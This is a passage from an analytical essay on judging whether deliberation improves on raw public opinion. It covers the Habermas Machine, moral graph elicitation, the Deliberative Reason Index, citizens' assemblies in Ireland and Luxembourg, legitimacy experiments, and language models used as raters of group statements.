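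Asking again later deals with some of that, because the group is no longer there. The OECD advises organisers to agree in advance on dates for going back to members. Suppose that 18 of the ministry's 20 citizens endorse the verdict on the last day and 11 do so six months later. The ministry should suspect that the mood in the room raised the first figure. It cannot be certain, since people also forget evidence and return to friends who never heard it. If 17 still endorsed the verdict, the evidence would be much clearer, because their endorsement would have survived the end of the group and the return to ordinary life. Late surveys can mislead, however, because nearly everyone answers during the event, while those who answer six months later may be the most enthusiastic.

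A control group shows how opinions would have changed without deliberation. Kim and colleagues used one, along with a follow-up survey, in a randomised trial on dementia research. People with advanced dementia often cannot consent to take part in a study, so a relative may have to decide for them as a "surrogate". The researchers recruited 503 people aged 50 or over by random telephone dialling and randomly assigned them to three groups. One group attended a day of teaching and discussion, one received only written information, and the control group received neither. All three answered the same questions at the start, just after the session and a month later.

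*How Important Is 'Accuracy' of Surrogate Decision-Making for Research Participation?* reports participants' views on four hypothetical studies, from a drug trial to an early test of gene transfer. Before the session, 92% were willing to join the drug trial if they developed dementia, and 48% were willing to join the gene transfer study. Depending on the study, 57% to 71% would also let a future surrogate override their stated wishes. Deliberation increased willingness to join each of the four studies.

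This is a better design than an exit survey. Random assignment means that the groups should have differed only in what the researchers gave them, so neither the news nor the experience of answering the questions twice can explain a difference between them. The comparison with written information is harder to interpret, because people in the deliberation group had a whole day, live teaching and conversation, and any of these could have produced an effect that a leaflet did not. The trial also measured whether people's opinions changed, not whether they agreed with a verdict. Scientists who need volunteers will welcome people's greater willingness to take part, but a critic who thinks the risks are too high could accept all the findings and still regret that change.

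The longest follow-up comes from America in One Room, a deliberative poll held in 2019. More than 500 American voters spent a weekend discussing five national issues, while a control group answered the same questions without attending. Fishkin and colleagues reported in 2024 that about a year later the two groups still differed in how they intended to vote and in how they actually voted. They attributed this to the weekend having made participants more politically engaged. The effect was more than a brief reaction to the event, but participants could have stayed engaged with politics without still agreeing with the conclusions they reached that weekend.

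### How the Habermas Machine writes for approval

Satisfaction and conformity are side effects that an organiser would like to avoid, but approval is the goal of the Habermas Machine, an AI system that drafts group statements. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it with more than 5,000 people in the UK, on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Participants wrote opinions that averaged 65 words, then ranked and criticised the statements that the system drafted from them.

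The system chose which statements to show the group by simulating an election. The researchers had trained a language model on statements that earlier participants rated as high quality, and this model drafted 16 candidates. A smaller model predicted how each member would rank the 16, and a voting rule picked the winner. The system repeated this to produce several statements. After the members gave their criticisms, it simulated new elections, with candidates drafted from the opinions, the criticisms and the first winner.

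The smaller model learned from earlier participants' rankings, which the researchers broke into pairs: this person preferred statement A to statement B. It gives each statement a score for each person. If the scores are a and b, the predicted probability that the person prefers A is

eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

If one statement scores a point higher than another, that person should therefore prefer it about 73% of the time. The voting rule, the Schulze method, then compares the statements two at a time. A statement that beats every other one wins, and if none does, the method uses chains of victories to choose the winner. The researchers chose this rule because near-copies do not split the vote. If six of the 16 drafts were almost identical, counting only first choices could divide their support and let a less popular statement win.

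The designers optimised the system to produce statements that members would agree with, so members' agreement with the winner shows that the optimisation worked. The later paper by Tessler and colleagues supports this. They removed parts of the system to see what each contributed, and found that the simulated election contributed most to the high endorsement. Comparisons with other ways of producing a statement, and measures that the system was not optimised for, are more useful evidence.

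### What participants and outside judges thought

In the main comparison, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and picked one member of each at random to act as mediator and write statements for the other five. The mediators were trained and earned a bonus whenever the group preferred their statement. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. They also rated the machine's statements higher for quality and personal agreement. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but its lead on personal agreement remained after the researchers allowed for length. The comparison was fair because both sets of statements were meant to please the same five people. It shows that the machine was somewhat better than paid amateurs at pleasing a group, but not that it is better than a professional.

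The researchers also asked 155 outside judges to rate the statements. The judges found the machine's statements clearer, more informative and less illogical than the human ones, better at capturing the majority's view, and less likely to express the writer's own opinion. Their ratings did not differ significantly on whether a statement summarised the opinions fairly, included the minority's view or was polarising. In their summary, Tessler and colleagues say the judges rated the machine higher for perceived fairness. This seems to rest on the finding about the writer's own opinion, since the machine showed no advantage on the direct question about a fair summary.

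These judges are a useful addition because they had no stake in the discussion and the system had not tried to predict their ratings. But they rated how well a statement represented a group, not whether they agreed with it, so a clear and accurate summary of five mistaken opinions should score well.

Three groups of new participants, totaling 1,692 people, then chose between the first winner and the revised statement. Between 64% and 68% preferred the revision. They might have liked it only because they had worked on it, so the researchers ran another experiment in which everyone wrote criticisms but the system ignored them for some of the statements. Participants still preferred the statements that used the criticisms. This is probably the paper's best evidence that the process makes statements fit better with what the members had said, because the members put the same effort into both kinds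 of statement.

Members' own positions also moved. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the percentages for and against, so a group split four to one scores 60 and a unanimous group scores 100. Average agreement rose by about eight points. One person changing sides moves a group of five by 40 points, so this is roughly one net change of side for every five groups. In one of the three sets of participants, the share of small groups that were unanimous rose from 23% to 39%. Similarly, people said they had moved closer to the group's opinion in 30% of rounds and had not changed in 60%. But in two thirds of rounds they said the final group statement expressed their current view better than their own original paragraph did, so some evidently felt that the machine had put their existing view better than they had.

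To test whether people were simply reacting to each other's opinions, the researchers had another 372 participants read and rate one another's paragraphs without seeing a group statement. Their agreement did not change. This rules out that explanation, but these participants also wrote no criticisms, so they had less reason to think again, and they saw no text presented as the view of the group, which may itself make people want to agree. A better control would test whether participants also moved towards a group statement that the system had written without using their opinions.

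Participants never met, which should have reduced the pressure to conform, and opinion did not always shift towards the larger side. The initial majority grew in about 30% of rounds and the minority in 20% to 26%. The researchers also used numbers to represent where each opinion and statement stood between "agree" and "disagree". Minorities made up 29% of members on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 after the criticisms. The system therefore took account of dissenters, although members on the whole still moved towards the majority.

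### The virtual citizens' assembly

Most of these participants had signed up to an online research site. For a more representative test, the researchers worked with the Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that recruits people for citizens' assemblies, to select 200 people who matched the UK population by age, gender, ethnicity, region and social class. They met online for an hour a week for three weeks in spring 2023, and every group discussed the same nine questions. Endorsement was about as high as before, and agreement within groups rose again.

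Because the groups shared the same questions, the researchers could check whether opinion in different groups moved in the same direction. They found some evidence of this on five of the nine questions. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, and support for encouraging national pride rose from 42% to 57%. Views on Brexit did not change.

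The groups may not have reached the same answer independently, because the same machine wrote for all of them and any slant in it would push them in the same direction. Tessler and colleagues checked whether groups that received more statements on the "agree" side moved further towards agreeing. The estimated effect was positive but not statistically significant, so a large bias is unlikely but a modest one is possible. The assembly also had no witnesses or fact-finding, unlike normal citizens' assemblies, so its members may have changed their minds about prisons without learning anything new about them.

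### Objections to measuring success by agreement

In *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, technology ethicist Henrik Skaug Sætra accepts the study's statistics but objects to what the researchers counted as success. He argues that people who write to a machine in isolation are not deliberating, because deliberation includes trust, empathy and the friction of dealing with someone who disagrees. The study measured agreement and endorsement, but not whether participants came to respect or understand the people on the other side. He worries that the system may become a "consensus machine" that finds wording everyone can accept without addressing the underlying conflict.

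He also suggests that people may judge a machine's statement differently from an identical statement by a human. If they assume a machine is neutral, they may look at its statements less critically. Agreement in any survey of participants might then reflect trust in the author rather than in the text. Researchers could test this quite easily by showing the same statement to two groups and telling one that a person wrote it.

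The objection about missing human contact is strongest when a society needs its members to get on with each other. It is weaker as a criticism of the output, because the ministry could get a sound recommendation on the donor rule from people who never met and a bad one from 20 people who had become friends. In judging whether the output improves on raw opinion, the more serious problem is that people can agree too easily.

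In their later paper, Tessler and colleagues warn that applying the same method to very large groups and optimising for endorsement might produce short, bland statements. They suggest splitting 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then looking for agreement between tables. Residents could inspect the statements at every level, which would make the process easier to check, but nobody has yet shown that the final statement would be any less bland.

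They also acknowledge that the system assumes people write sincerely. Someone who understood how it worked might misstate her opinion to pull the result her way, which is more likely when a real policy is at stake than in a paid experiment. The model that predicts rankings may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English, in which case the candidates that reach the group would suit other members better. As one remedy, they propose showing participants the predictions and letting them correct mistakes.

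Participants reported feeling most of the time that they had influenced the outcome, and almost never feeling unwanted pressure to adopt a view. These responses are reassuring about coercion, but they do not fully answer Sætra's concern about the missing human element, because they describe how people felt about the process and not how they felt about each other before and after it.

It is also somewhat unclear what endorsement means here. Participants were asked whether they personally agreed with a statement, but Tessler and colleagues accept that some may have endorsed it because it seemed the result of a fair process, even though they did not fully share its view. The ministry would want to know which reason people had, because seven citizens who think the donor verdict is right give it very different support from seven who think it is wrong but fairly reached, even though both groups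 might tick "agree".

### Voting on which value is wiser

Another approach is to ask participants whether a change of values is an improvement. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) describes moral graph elicitation, a method for deciding how an AI system should respond to difficult requests. The researchers tried it on 500 people representative of Americans by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three cases, such as a Christian girl who asks a chatbot for advice about having an abortion.

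A chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4 then interviewed the participant. When someone offered a slogan, it asked what they had paid attention to in similar choices of their own, or what someone they admired would pay attention to. It turned the answers into a "values card", a short list of what matters to a person in that kind of choice. 97% of participants ended up with a card, and even people who began with "abortion is murder" could get to one.

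Next, GPT-4 wrote stories about imaginary people who had lived by one value and come to live by another. Each participant read three such stories and said whether the person had become wiser. By "wiser", Klingefjord and colleagues meant that the new value makes the old one unnecessary, because it clarifies what was important in the old one or balances it against something else. If most voters said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second. The result was a "moral graph" with 85 values and 100 arrows. The team picked the winning values with PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages, which gives a value more weight if highly ranked values point to it.

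If voters thought B wiser than A, C wiser than B, and A wiser than C, their votes would form a cycle, and none of the three values would rank as the wisest. Klingefjord and colleagues found one small cycle and left its arrows out when they combined the votes. They present the near-absence of cycles as a sign that participants could build a coherent graph on divisive subjects.

Majority votes can easily go in circles, so avoiding cycles is a real achievement, but it is weaker evidence than it sounds. With 85 values there are 3,570 possible pairs, and 100 arrows cover fewer than 3% of them. A cycle can form only where arrows connect. Even then, three values all connected to each other form a cycle only one time in four if the arrows' directions are random. A graph with ten such triangles would have two or three cycles by chance, and a graph with hardly any would have almost none, however confused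 the voters were. A better test would compare the number of cycles with the number expected if the arrows in the same graph pointed in random directions.

The stories are a bigger problem. GPT-4 proposed the changes in values and wrote each story to make the change look like a gain in wisdom. If it ranked values consistently, its stories could pass that ranking on to the voters, and the graph would have no cycles because GPT-4 was consistent. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the model could bias the results and that nobody yet knows how far a convincing story can sway people. A good test would be to show half the voters a story in which the same two values change in the opposite direction. If both groups thought the person had become wiser, the votes would reflect the storytelling.

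Even a large graph with no cycles would show only that the majority's comparisons were consistent with each other, not that the values at the top were right.

In the exit survey, 89% of participants felt that the process represented them well, 70% said they had learned something about other people's values, and 75% had gained respect for other participants. The researchers also showed each participant their own value next to one that voters thought wiser and one that voters thought less wise, and 89% agreed that theirs was in a fair position. The second result is more informative than general satisfaction because it includes people who had just learned that others preferred a different value. But participants were judging only where their own value stood between two others, and they could accept that position without having a view on the other 82 values.

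The researchers ran two comparison exercises with similar samples on Pol.is, which maps opinions by votes. Moral graph elicitation scored higher on every relevant survey question. Like the Habermas Machine results, these come from the team that designed the method, and participants answered soon after finishing. It would be valuable for outside researchers to repeat the comparison and survey participants a month later.

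### Comparing reasons with choices

The surveys described so far ask participants for their opinion of a process or its output. Simon Niemeyer, Francesco Veri and colleagues developed the Deliberative Reason Index, which instead uses participants' answers to measure whether members of a group share an understanding of how reasons lead to choices. Two people can share this understanding and still disagree about what to do. *Automatic generation of DRI Statements* (2025) explains that the index was meant to move beyond judging deliberation by whether people end up agreeing.

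Before and after the discussion, every member ranks or rates a list of considerations and a list of policy options. An evaluator takes each pair of members and calculates two correlations between them, one for the considerations and one for the options. A correlation of 1 means that the two people put everything in the same order, and −1 that their orders are exactly opposite. According to *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026), the index depends on the gap between the two correlations, averaged over all pairs, and runs from −1 to 1. With N pairs, and with r and q as a pair's correlations on considerations and on options, this amounts to

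DRI = 1 − (1/N) × Σ |r − q|

A jury of 20 has 190 pairs. Here is one of them, Ana and Ben, ranking four considerations and four options for the donor rule, with 1 as the most important or most preferred:

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| **Considerations** | | |
| More kidneys for everyone | 1 | 2 |
| Fairness to people who cannot donate | 2 | 1 |
| Rewarding people who are willing to give | 3 | 3 |
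| Keeping the rules simple | 4 | 4 |
| **Options** | | |
| Full priority for registered donors | 1 | 4 |
| Priority only to break ties | 2 | 3 |
| No priority, but more publicity | 3 | 2 |
| No change | 4 | 1 |

Spearman's correlation uses only the order of the items. With four items, it is 1 minus a tenth of the sum of the squared differences in rank. Ana's and Ben's rankings of the considerations differ by 1, 1, 0 and 0, so r is 1 − 2/10 = 0.8. Their rankings of the options differ by 3, 1, 1 and 3, so q is 1 − 20/10 = −1. The gap between r and q is 1.8, so the pair scores 1 − 1.8 = −0.8. Ana and Ben care about nearly the same things but want opposite policies, so at least one of them is probably mistaken about what the policies would do.

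Suppose a witness explains how many extra kidneys the rule is likely to produce, and Ben then ranks tie-breaking first, full priority second, publicity third and no change last. Both correlations are now 0.8, so the gap between them disappears and the pair scores 1. Ana and Ben would also have scored 1 if they had started with opposite priorities and opposite choices, even though they would have agreed on nothing.

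This measure has advantages over a satisfaction survey. Jurors cannot raise the score by saying they enjoyed the event, and a group cannot raise it by agreeing on a vague statement. The evaluator does not need a view on organ donation, but somebody has to choose the considerations and options. A list that left out fairness to people who cannot donate would be misleading. A control group would still be useful, because answering the same questions twice may by itself make people more consistent.

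The index does not distinguish learning from rationalising, however. Suppose that Ben ignores the witness and keeps his choices, but decides that he really cared most about simple rules, followed by rewarding donors, then fairness, then more kidneys. Now r is −1, q is −1, and the pair again scores 1. This is the same score as when Ben changed his conclusion to suit the evidence, although this time he has only adjusted his reasons to fit the conclusion he already had. A group whose members all adopt the same ranking of both lists out of politeness also scores 1. To separate these cases, an evaluator would have to look at which answers changed and ask Ben why.

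## Surveys and votes of people who did not take part

The jurors who rejected the donor rule may stand by their verdict for reasons unrelated to its merits, such as the four days they spent on it. The ministry could avoid this problem by surveying people who took no part, but their answers are hard to interpret. If they agree with the verdict, the ministry could probably have got the same answer from an ordinary survey. If they disagree, the ministry cannot tell from the survey whether the jurors understood something that outsiders have not or talked each other into a mistake.

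The difficulty is greatest when the outsiders know nothing about the discussion, because they will probably answer as the first respondents did, with 62% for the rule. The jury would then fail only because its members had thought about the question and changed their minds.

The dilemma is a little less severe than this suggests. Agreement on the main question can hide useful additions, as when the English jury on assisted dying matched the national surveys but attached conditions to its support. Disagreement can also be too large to be a likely result of the ministry picking unusual jurors by chance. If 62% of the public support the rule, 20 people picked at random would include seven or fewer supporters only about once in 75 draws. The more likely explanations are that the four days changed jurors' minds or that people willing to give up four days already thought differently.

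How much the ministry can learn depends on what it tells the outsiders. It can compare the verdict with their existing opinions without showing it to them. It can show them the verdict, with or without the jurors' reasons, and ask whether they agree. Or it can ask whether they would accept the decision as legitimate even if they think it is wrong.

### Ireland's assembly and the 2018 referendum

In 1983 Irish voters added the Eighth Amendment to their constitution, which banned abortion in almost all circumstances. In April 2017 a Citizens' Assembly of randomly selected people voted on whether and how to change it. Members supported abortion without restriction as to reason by 52 votes to 29 (64% to 36%), and Her.ie reported that six others preferred not to state an opinion. The Irish Times' *Assembly vote puts abortion issue back in politicians’ hands* described this result as a surprise.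 In a referendum on 25 May 2018, 66% of voters chose to remove the ban. Turnout was 64%, and every constituency except Donegal voted for change, according to Palese's *The Irish abortion referendum* (2018).

The assembly's 64% and the referendum's 66% come from different questions, so their closeness does not strongly confirm the assembly's judgment. As de Londras et al. (2018) explain, voters approved a clause that allows the law to regulate abortion. Someone could vote for it and still oppose abortion on request, although the government had already proposed to allow that up to 12 weeks. In the assembly's most similar ballot, The Journal reported, 57% of members voted to let parliament decide, but the alternative was a new constitutional provision on abortion, not the existing ban. In an earlier ballot, according to South East Radio's *Citizens Assembly Recommends 8th Amendment Referendum*,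 over 87% voted against keeping the Eighth Amendment in full. Someone who already knew the referendum result could therefore pick whichever of 57%, 64% and 87% matched it best. With only 81 votes in the assembly, sampling error alone is about ten percentage points either way, so a gap of only two points is partly luck.

The result of the comparison also depends on when someone makes it. A month after the assembly's vote, The Irish Times' *Opinion poll shows voters cautious on abortion* reported that most voters rejected the assembly's view on abortion on request and overwhelmingly opposed abortion on socio-economic grounds. Involve's *Citizens assembly behind Irish abortion referendum* (2018) puts support in that poll at 23%. In November 2017 Amnesty International Ireland (2017), which campaigned for reform, published a poll in which 60% supported abortion on request and 57% on socio-economic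 grounds. Opinion may have moved in six months, but the change is so large that the two polls probably asked quite different questions. An evaluator would have failed the assembly in May 2017 and passed it in May 2018, although its verdict had not changed.

Similar totals can also hide disagreement about the details. Amnesty's 60% is close to the assembly's 64%, but The Journal noted that 21% of the poll's respondents wanted access on request with no time limit, compared with 5% of the assembly.

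The referendum was not an independent check either. A parliamentary committee followed the assembly's recommendations in proposing the referendum and the outline of a new law. In an exit poll, voters who knew about the assembly were more likely to have voted for change. The assembly may have persuaded them, or people who follow politics closely enough to know about it may have been more liberal anyway. If it did persuade them, it caused part of the agreement between the assembly and the public.

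Even if the assembly's vote had matched the referendum result exactly on the same question, that would not show that the assembly was right. In 1983, 67% of voters supported putting the ban into the constitution. If agreement with a referendum proved a moral judgment correct, the ban would have been correct in 1983 and wrong in 2018.

The match still suggests that an assembly can anticipate where public opinion will settle, since after a year of public argument Irish voters took broadly the same side as 87 people who had thought about the issue earlier and in more depth. But this is one much-discussed success. In *Scaling Up?*, Germann, Marien and Muradova (2022) mention that an assembly's plan to overhaul British Columbia's electoral system failed in a referendum.

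### Asking outsiders whether they agree

In 2022 the government of Luxembourg asked 100 randomly selected people who lived or worked in the country to spend five weekends on climate policy. They produced 56 recommendations, mostly for stricter measures. Paulis, Pilet and colleagues had been surveying a panel that mirrored the population, and in November 2022 they asked its 1,777 remaining members about five of the recommendations (*When climate assemblies call for stringent climate mitigation policies*).

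The panel's average agreement with all five measures fell below the midpoint of a 0 to 10 scale: 3.7 for cutting livestock numbers, 4.0 for lower speed limits, 4.3 for promoting vegetarian meals, 4.6 for taxes on the fossil fuels that companies use, and 4.7 for taxes on those that citizens use. A supporter of the assembly can blame the panel's lack of information, since the assembly had spent five weekends with experts while the panel had read a short introduction. A critic can reply that the assembly lost touch with how people live in a country that depends on cars.

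The survey is also a harder test than it might appear, because the researchers chose the five proposals partly for their ambition. The public may well have liked many of the other 51 proposals.

The panel also did not rate exactly what the assembly had proposed, because the researchers simplified the wording for clarity. The assembly wanted a motorway limit of 90 km/h during office hours and 100 km/h at other times, but the survey asked about a milder limit of 110 km/h. The assembly also wanted to return the revenue from citizens' carbon taxes to the population, whereas the survey mentioned lower taxes on renewable energy investments. Someone worried about poor households could reasonably accept the assembly's tax proposal and reject the survey's. A ministry that surveys outsiders about a jury's proposals should therefore show them the original text, or ask some jurors to check the summary.

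Paulis and colleagues then asked how acceptable it would be for the authorities to carry out the proposals. The average was 4.0, and acceptance rose by 0.88 points for each extra point of agreement. Believing that climate assemblies are fair and competent was not significantly linked to acceptance overall, but it was among people who disliked the proposals. The researchers conclude that assemblies can help win the consent of people on the losing side.

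This conclusion needs some caution because people were not randomly assigned to think well of assemblies. Those who did may be more accommodating in general, although the researchers controlled for education, political views and several other differences. They also counted anyone at or above the average agreement of 4.3 as a "winner", including some people who disagreed on balance. The strong link between agreement and acceptance is also not very informative, because the two questions are so similar.

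### Giving outsiders the reasons

It seems unfair to ask outsiders about a verdict without telling them what the jurors learned. The ministry could give a fresh sample of people two pages with the main arguments for and against the donor rule. If support then fell from 62% to 40%, the ministry would know that the jurors' reasons also persuade people who felt no pressure from 19 other jurors. But a persuasive bad argument would have the same effect, so the two pages should include the reasons of the seven jurors who voted for the rule.

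The more the ministry explains to the people it surveys, the less it can learn from them about ordinary opinion. If they receive all the evidence and time to discuss it, they are effectively a second jury, and surveying them tests whether the process gives the same result twice. A two-page briefing makes them depend heavily on whoever wrote it.

*Deliberation Beyond the Room*, by Heimann and Veri, describes a survey experiment that uses real recommendations from the Swiss Bevölkerungsrat 2025, a citizens' assembly, and arguments for and against them. Some respondents read that the recommendation came from the assembly, and others that it came from parliament. The researchers also vary whether the surrounding debate is civil and whether a strong or weak majority backed the recommendation. This design suits the ministry's purposes because it can separate the effect of the arguments from the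 effect of knowing who made them.

An experiment in five countries shows that telling outsiders an assembly's conclusion and process, but not its arguments, may have little effect. In *Climate change assemblies as spaces for the potential mitigation of climate policy misperceptions*, Suiter, Saude and McNally surveyed 5,556 people in France, Germany, Ireland, Italy and Poland in 2023. Most read a short description of a fictitious assembly, which had concluded that money and profit motives were behind many arguments for delaying climate action. One version stressed that members reflected society and talked in small groups. Another added that they heard from a broad range of scientists, and a third that anyone could watch online and send in questions. A control group read nothing about an assembly.

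Respondents rated two statements before and after reading a description: that climate policies are harmful, and that they are ineffective and technology will solve the problem. None of the descriptions had a significant effect on the first statement. About a third of respondents moved towards agreeing with it, about a third moved towards disagreeing, and the rest did not move. On the second statement, people who read that the public could send in questions moved slightly towards disagreeing, by about 0.12 points on a ten-point scale (0.13 standard deviations). The effect was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for multiple comparisons. Among strong climate sceptics, the description that stressed how members reflected society had a somewhat larger effect on the second statement.

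Suiter and colleagues conclude that reading about an assembly makes little difference to most people. But the design made an effect unlikely, because a conclusion about the motives of people who oppose climate policies is not evidence about whether the policies work. The experiment is also not content-neutral, because the researchers treated both statements as misperceptions and counted disagreement with them as an improvement. This is easier to defend for a factual claim about technology than for a judgment about whether a policy does more harm than good.

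### Asking whether outsiders accept the decision

People can think a decision is wrong and still accept it because they think the process was fair. Checking for this in the donor case would mean asking supporters of the rule whether they could accept its rejection.

Germann and colleagues tested this on 1,309 Irish adults, who read about an imaginary decision on a universal basic income of €200 a week. The researchers asked for their opinions, then told them all that the decision had gone against their view. For a third, no assembly had been involved. Another third read that an assembly had also opposed their view and that the decision followed its advice. The rest read that the assembly had agreed with them but that parliament or the voters had overruled it.

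An assembly raised ratings of the process's fairness by 0.70 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and willingness to accept the decision by 0.36. Holding a referendum instead of leaving the decision to parliament raised both more, by 1.47 and 1.15 points. The assembly helped mostly when the decision followed its advice, and mostly among people who distrusted politicians.

Van Dijk and Lefevere (2022), in *Can the use of minipublics backfire?*, ran a similar experiment with 3,102 people in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking region of Belgium. Respondents read imitation newspaper articles about how the government would spend €10 million on transport. In some, an assembly of 50 randomly selected citizens had recommended two measures, and the government had adopted both, one or neither. In others, the government decided by itself or after consulting experts and interest groups. The table shows how average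 ratings differed from those for a decision without an assembly.

| Rating | Advice followed | Advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness, Ireland (0 to 10) | +0.96 | +0.45 |
| Acceptance, Ireland (0 to 10) | +0.58 | +0.14 (not significant) |
| Fairness, Flanders (1 to 7) | +0.64 | −0.64 |
| Acceptance, Flanders (1 to 7) | +0.45 | −0.53 |

An assembly whose advice the government rejected did some good in Ireland and clear harm in Flanders. One possible reason is that all the Irish respondents had first read about assemblies, so those in the group without one knew that decision-makers could have consulted citizens but hadn't. The Flemish comparison group read nothing about assemblies, so nothing prompted them to notice the lack of one. Neither sample was fully representative. The Irish one had too few people with little education, and the Flemish one had too many older, educated men with an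 interest in politics.

Ratings like these depend on what governments do afterwards, which juries don't control. Even when the Flemish government adopted one of the two measures, ratings were 0.15 to 0.32 points lower than without an assembly. Partial adoption is common. Van Dijk and Lefevere cite an OECD review of 55 minipublics in which about half had some of their recommendations carried out, four in ten had all of them and one in ten had none.

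The greater problem is that the ratings have almost no connection with the quality of the advice. In the Flemish experiment, a computer drew the assembly's two recommendations at random from a list of eight, yet respondents still found the decision fairer and more acceptable when the government followed the recommendations. In Ireland, opponents of a basic income read about an assembly that backed it, supporters read about one that rejected it, and the average rating across both groups rose. An assembly can therefore pass this test whatever it recommends. The test is a reasonable way to find out whether people will put up with a decision, but the ministry could not use it to learn whether the jury's verdict was better than the survey's.

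Graham's *Deliberative, Representative, or Both?* (2026) comes closest to comparing refined judgments with raw opinion. In an experiment with 2,376 people and 42 policy issues, he compared citizens' assemblies with experts, public meetings, written consultations, opinion polls and interest groups as sources of advice. Assemblies made decisions seem more legitimate than taking no advice at all, but they ranked in the middle, behind experts and written consultations. Opinion polls were the only source that made decisions seem less legitimate.

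People apparently think better of a government that consults an assembly than of one that consults a poll. But it made no noticeable difference whether the description stressed the assembly's deliberation, its representativeness or both. If respondents had valued the discussion that is supposed to improve raw opinion, stressing it should have helped. Advice also did not improve people's view of referendums, which they already rated as more legitimate.

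Graham also found that advice made the decision seem more legitimate, especially to people who disliked it, but did not make them more willing to accept it. In the Irish experiment, by contrast, people on the losing side did become somewhat more accepting. Graham's result is the better guide to the average case because he covered a wider range of issues, but either result could apply to a ministry deciding on one particular rule.

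### Language models as outside raters

Surveying a new sample of people about every draft of a statement is slow and expensive. Outside judges evaluated the Habermas Machine's statements, but a system that produces thousands of drafts would need many more judges. Some researchers therefore train or prompt language models to predict what people would think.

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) presents DeliberationBank, a dataset for testing how well AI summaries represent people's opinions. The researchers asked ten questions, on subjects such as tipping, tariffs and refugees, with 300 Americans answering each. Five language models wrote 750 summaries of the answers. Then 4,500 people who had not contributed to the summaries each wrote their own opinion on one of the questions and rated a summary for that question. They scored how well it reflected their view, how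 informative and neutral it was, and whether they would approve of policymakers using it.

The researchers used 80% of these ratings to train a small model, DeliberationJudge. It receives a question, one person's opinion and a summary, and predicts the scores that person would give. On the remaining ratings, its predictions correlated at about 0.48 with people's actual scores. General-purpose models given the same instructions as the human raters never exceeded a correlation of 0.4, and the best of them averaged about 0.20. These models were from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

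A correlation of 0.48 is respectable for predicting one person's opinion, which depends partly on mood and on how that person uses a five-point scale. But six people rated each summary and the researchers split the ratings at random, so the model had already seen other people's scores for nearly every summary in the test. This made the test easier. On two new questions, about phones in schools and flexible working, the correlations fell to between 0.05 and 0.23. A ministry that used this model for the donor rule would probably learn very little.

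The paper also reports how well DeliberationJudge ranks the five models that wrote the summaries. Its rank correlation with human ratings was 0.70 overall, 0.60 for representativeness (how well summaries reflected people's views), 0.90 for neutrality and for policy approval, and 1.00 for informativeness. Five models can be ordered in only 120 ways, 14 of which would score at least 0.70, so a random ordering would do at least as well as DeliberationJudge's overall result about 12% of the time. It would score at least 0.60 17.5% of the time. The evidence is therefore weakest for representativeness, the quality a fresh sample is best placed to judge.

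The researchers then used DeliberationJudge to compare 18 models. The scores ranged only from 0.550 to 0.622 on a scale from 0 to 1, so small errors by the judge could easily change the models' order.

*Habermolt* is a public website where an AI agent interviews each user and then takes part in discussions on the user's behalf, writing opinions and ranking possible group statements. The researchers used ten discussions from the site to compare ten ways of producing a group statement, with a judge model instead of human raters. For each agent, they gave the judge model the user's profile and the agent's opinion, and asked which of two statements represented that agent better. One was always the same baseline, a statement that a model had written in a single step.

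Language models sometimes favour whichever text comes first. The researchers therefore asked about each pair twice, in both orders, and counted an agent only if the judge chose the same statement both times. This check is useful and easy to run, but it keeps only the agents for whom the judge found a clear difference between the statements, so a win rate of 60% does not mean that 60% of all agents preferred the statement.

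The check does not address other biases, such as a preference for a certain style. When the researchers used two judges, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, both gave the highest score to the site's own method, in which agents write and rank the statements. But they disagreed about a method that told a single model to be as specific as possible. It beat the baseline 26% of the time according to the OpenAI judge and 87% according to the Anthropic judge. The researchers conclude that agents do not recognise these specific statements as their own. That fits the OpenAI judge's result, but the Anthropic judge ranked the method third out of ten, almost level with second place. The average of the two results, about 57%, is far from both. Settling the matter would require asking the users.

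### When the rater shares the writer's mistakes

A language model is most misleading as a rater when it makes the same mistakes as the system it rates. Suppose a model drafts a statement for the ministry's jury and leaves out people whose medical history prevents them from donating. If the rating model also tends to overlook them, it will rate the statement as complete, however many times the ministry repeats the rating.

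This is most likely when the same model writes and judges the statements. *Habermolt* first used a single OpenAI judge for statements written by OpenAI and Google models, and the win rates varied considerably depending on which company's model had written each statement. It then had a Google model write all the new statements and used judges from two other companies. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* recommends human raters who can mark the exact passages that misrepresent someone. It cites CounselBench, a study with 2,000 expert evaluations, in which model judges consistently overrated answers written by models and missed safety problems.

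Using another company's model removes only some of the risk, because models learn from much of the same text. *Habermolt* provides some evidence of this. Opinions that its agents wrote without a fresh interview were very similar to each other, and in one discussion 36 of 54 began with the same phrase. Agents that users ran on their own systems, presumably with a wider variety of models, produced opinions that were just as similar. A judge with the same habits might not see this similarity as a problem.

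The DeliberationBank paper suggests that developers could use DeliberationJudge to train better summarising models. That may well improve the summaries, but the judge's scores would then be a less reliable test of them, because the models would have been trained to score well and the summaries would reflect any quirks in the judge's preferences.

Their finding about minority views shows how hard such errors are to detect. People who thought that most Americans disagreed with them received lower scores for how well the summaries reflected their views, by up to 0.08 on the question about tariffs. The researchers conclude that the summarising models underrepresent minority views. This is plausible, and randomly chosen groups showed almost no gap. But the scores came from DeliberationJudge, which was trained on few unusual opinions and may be worse at recognising them in a summary. Asking the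 people themselves would show whether the summaries misrepresented their views or the judge scored the summaries wrongly.

The ministry could check for shared mistakes with fairly few human ratings. It could ask 200 people to rate statements on the donor rule, some written by a model and some by a person, and compare their scores with the judge's. If the judge overrates only the model's statements, it is unreliable for deciding whether a model drafts better than a person. The ministry could also delete an important objection from a good statement and see whether the judge lowers its score. Neither check would catch a mistake that the 200 people also make.

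## Review by experts

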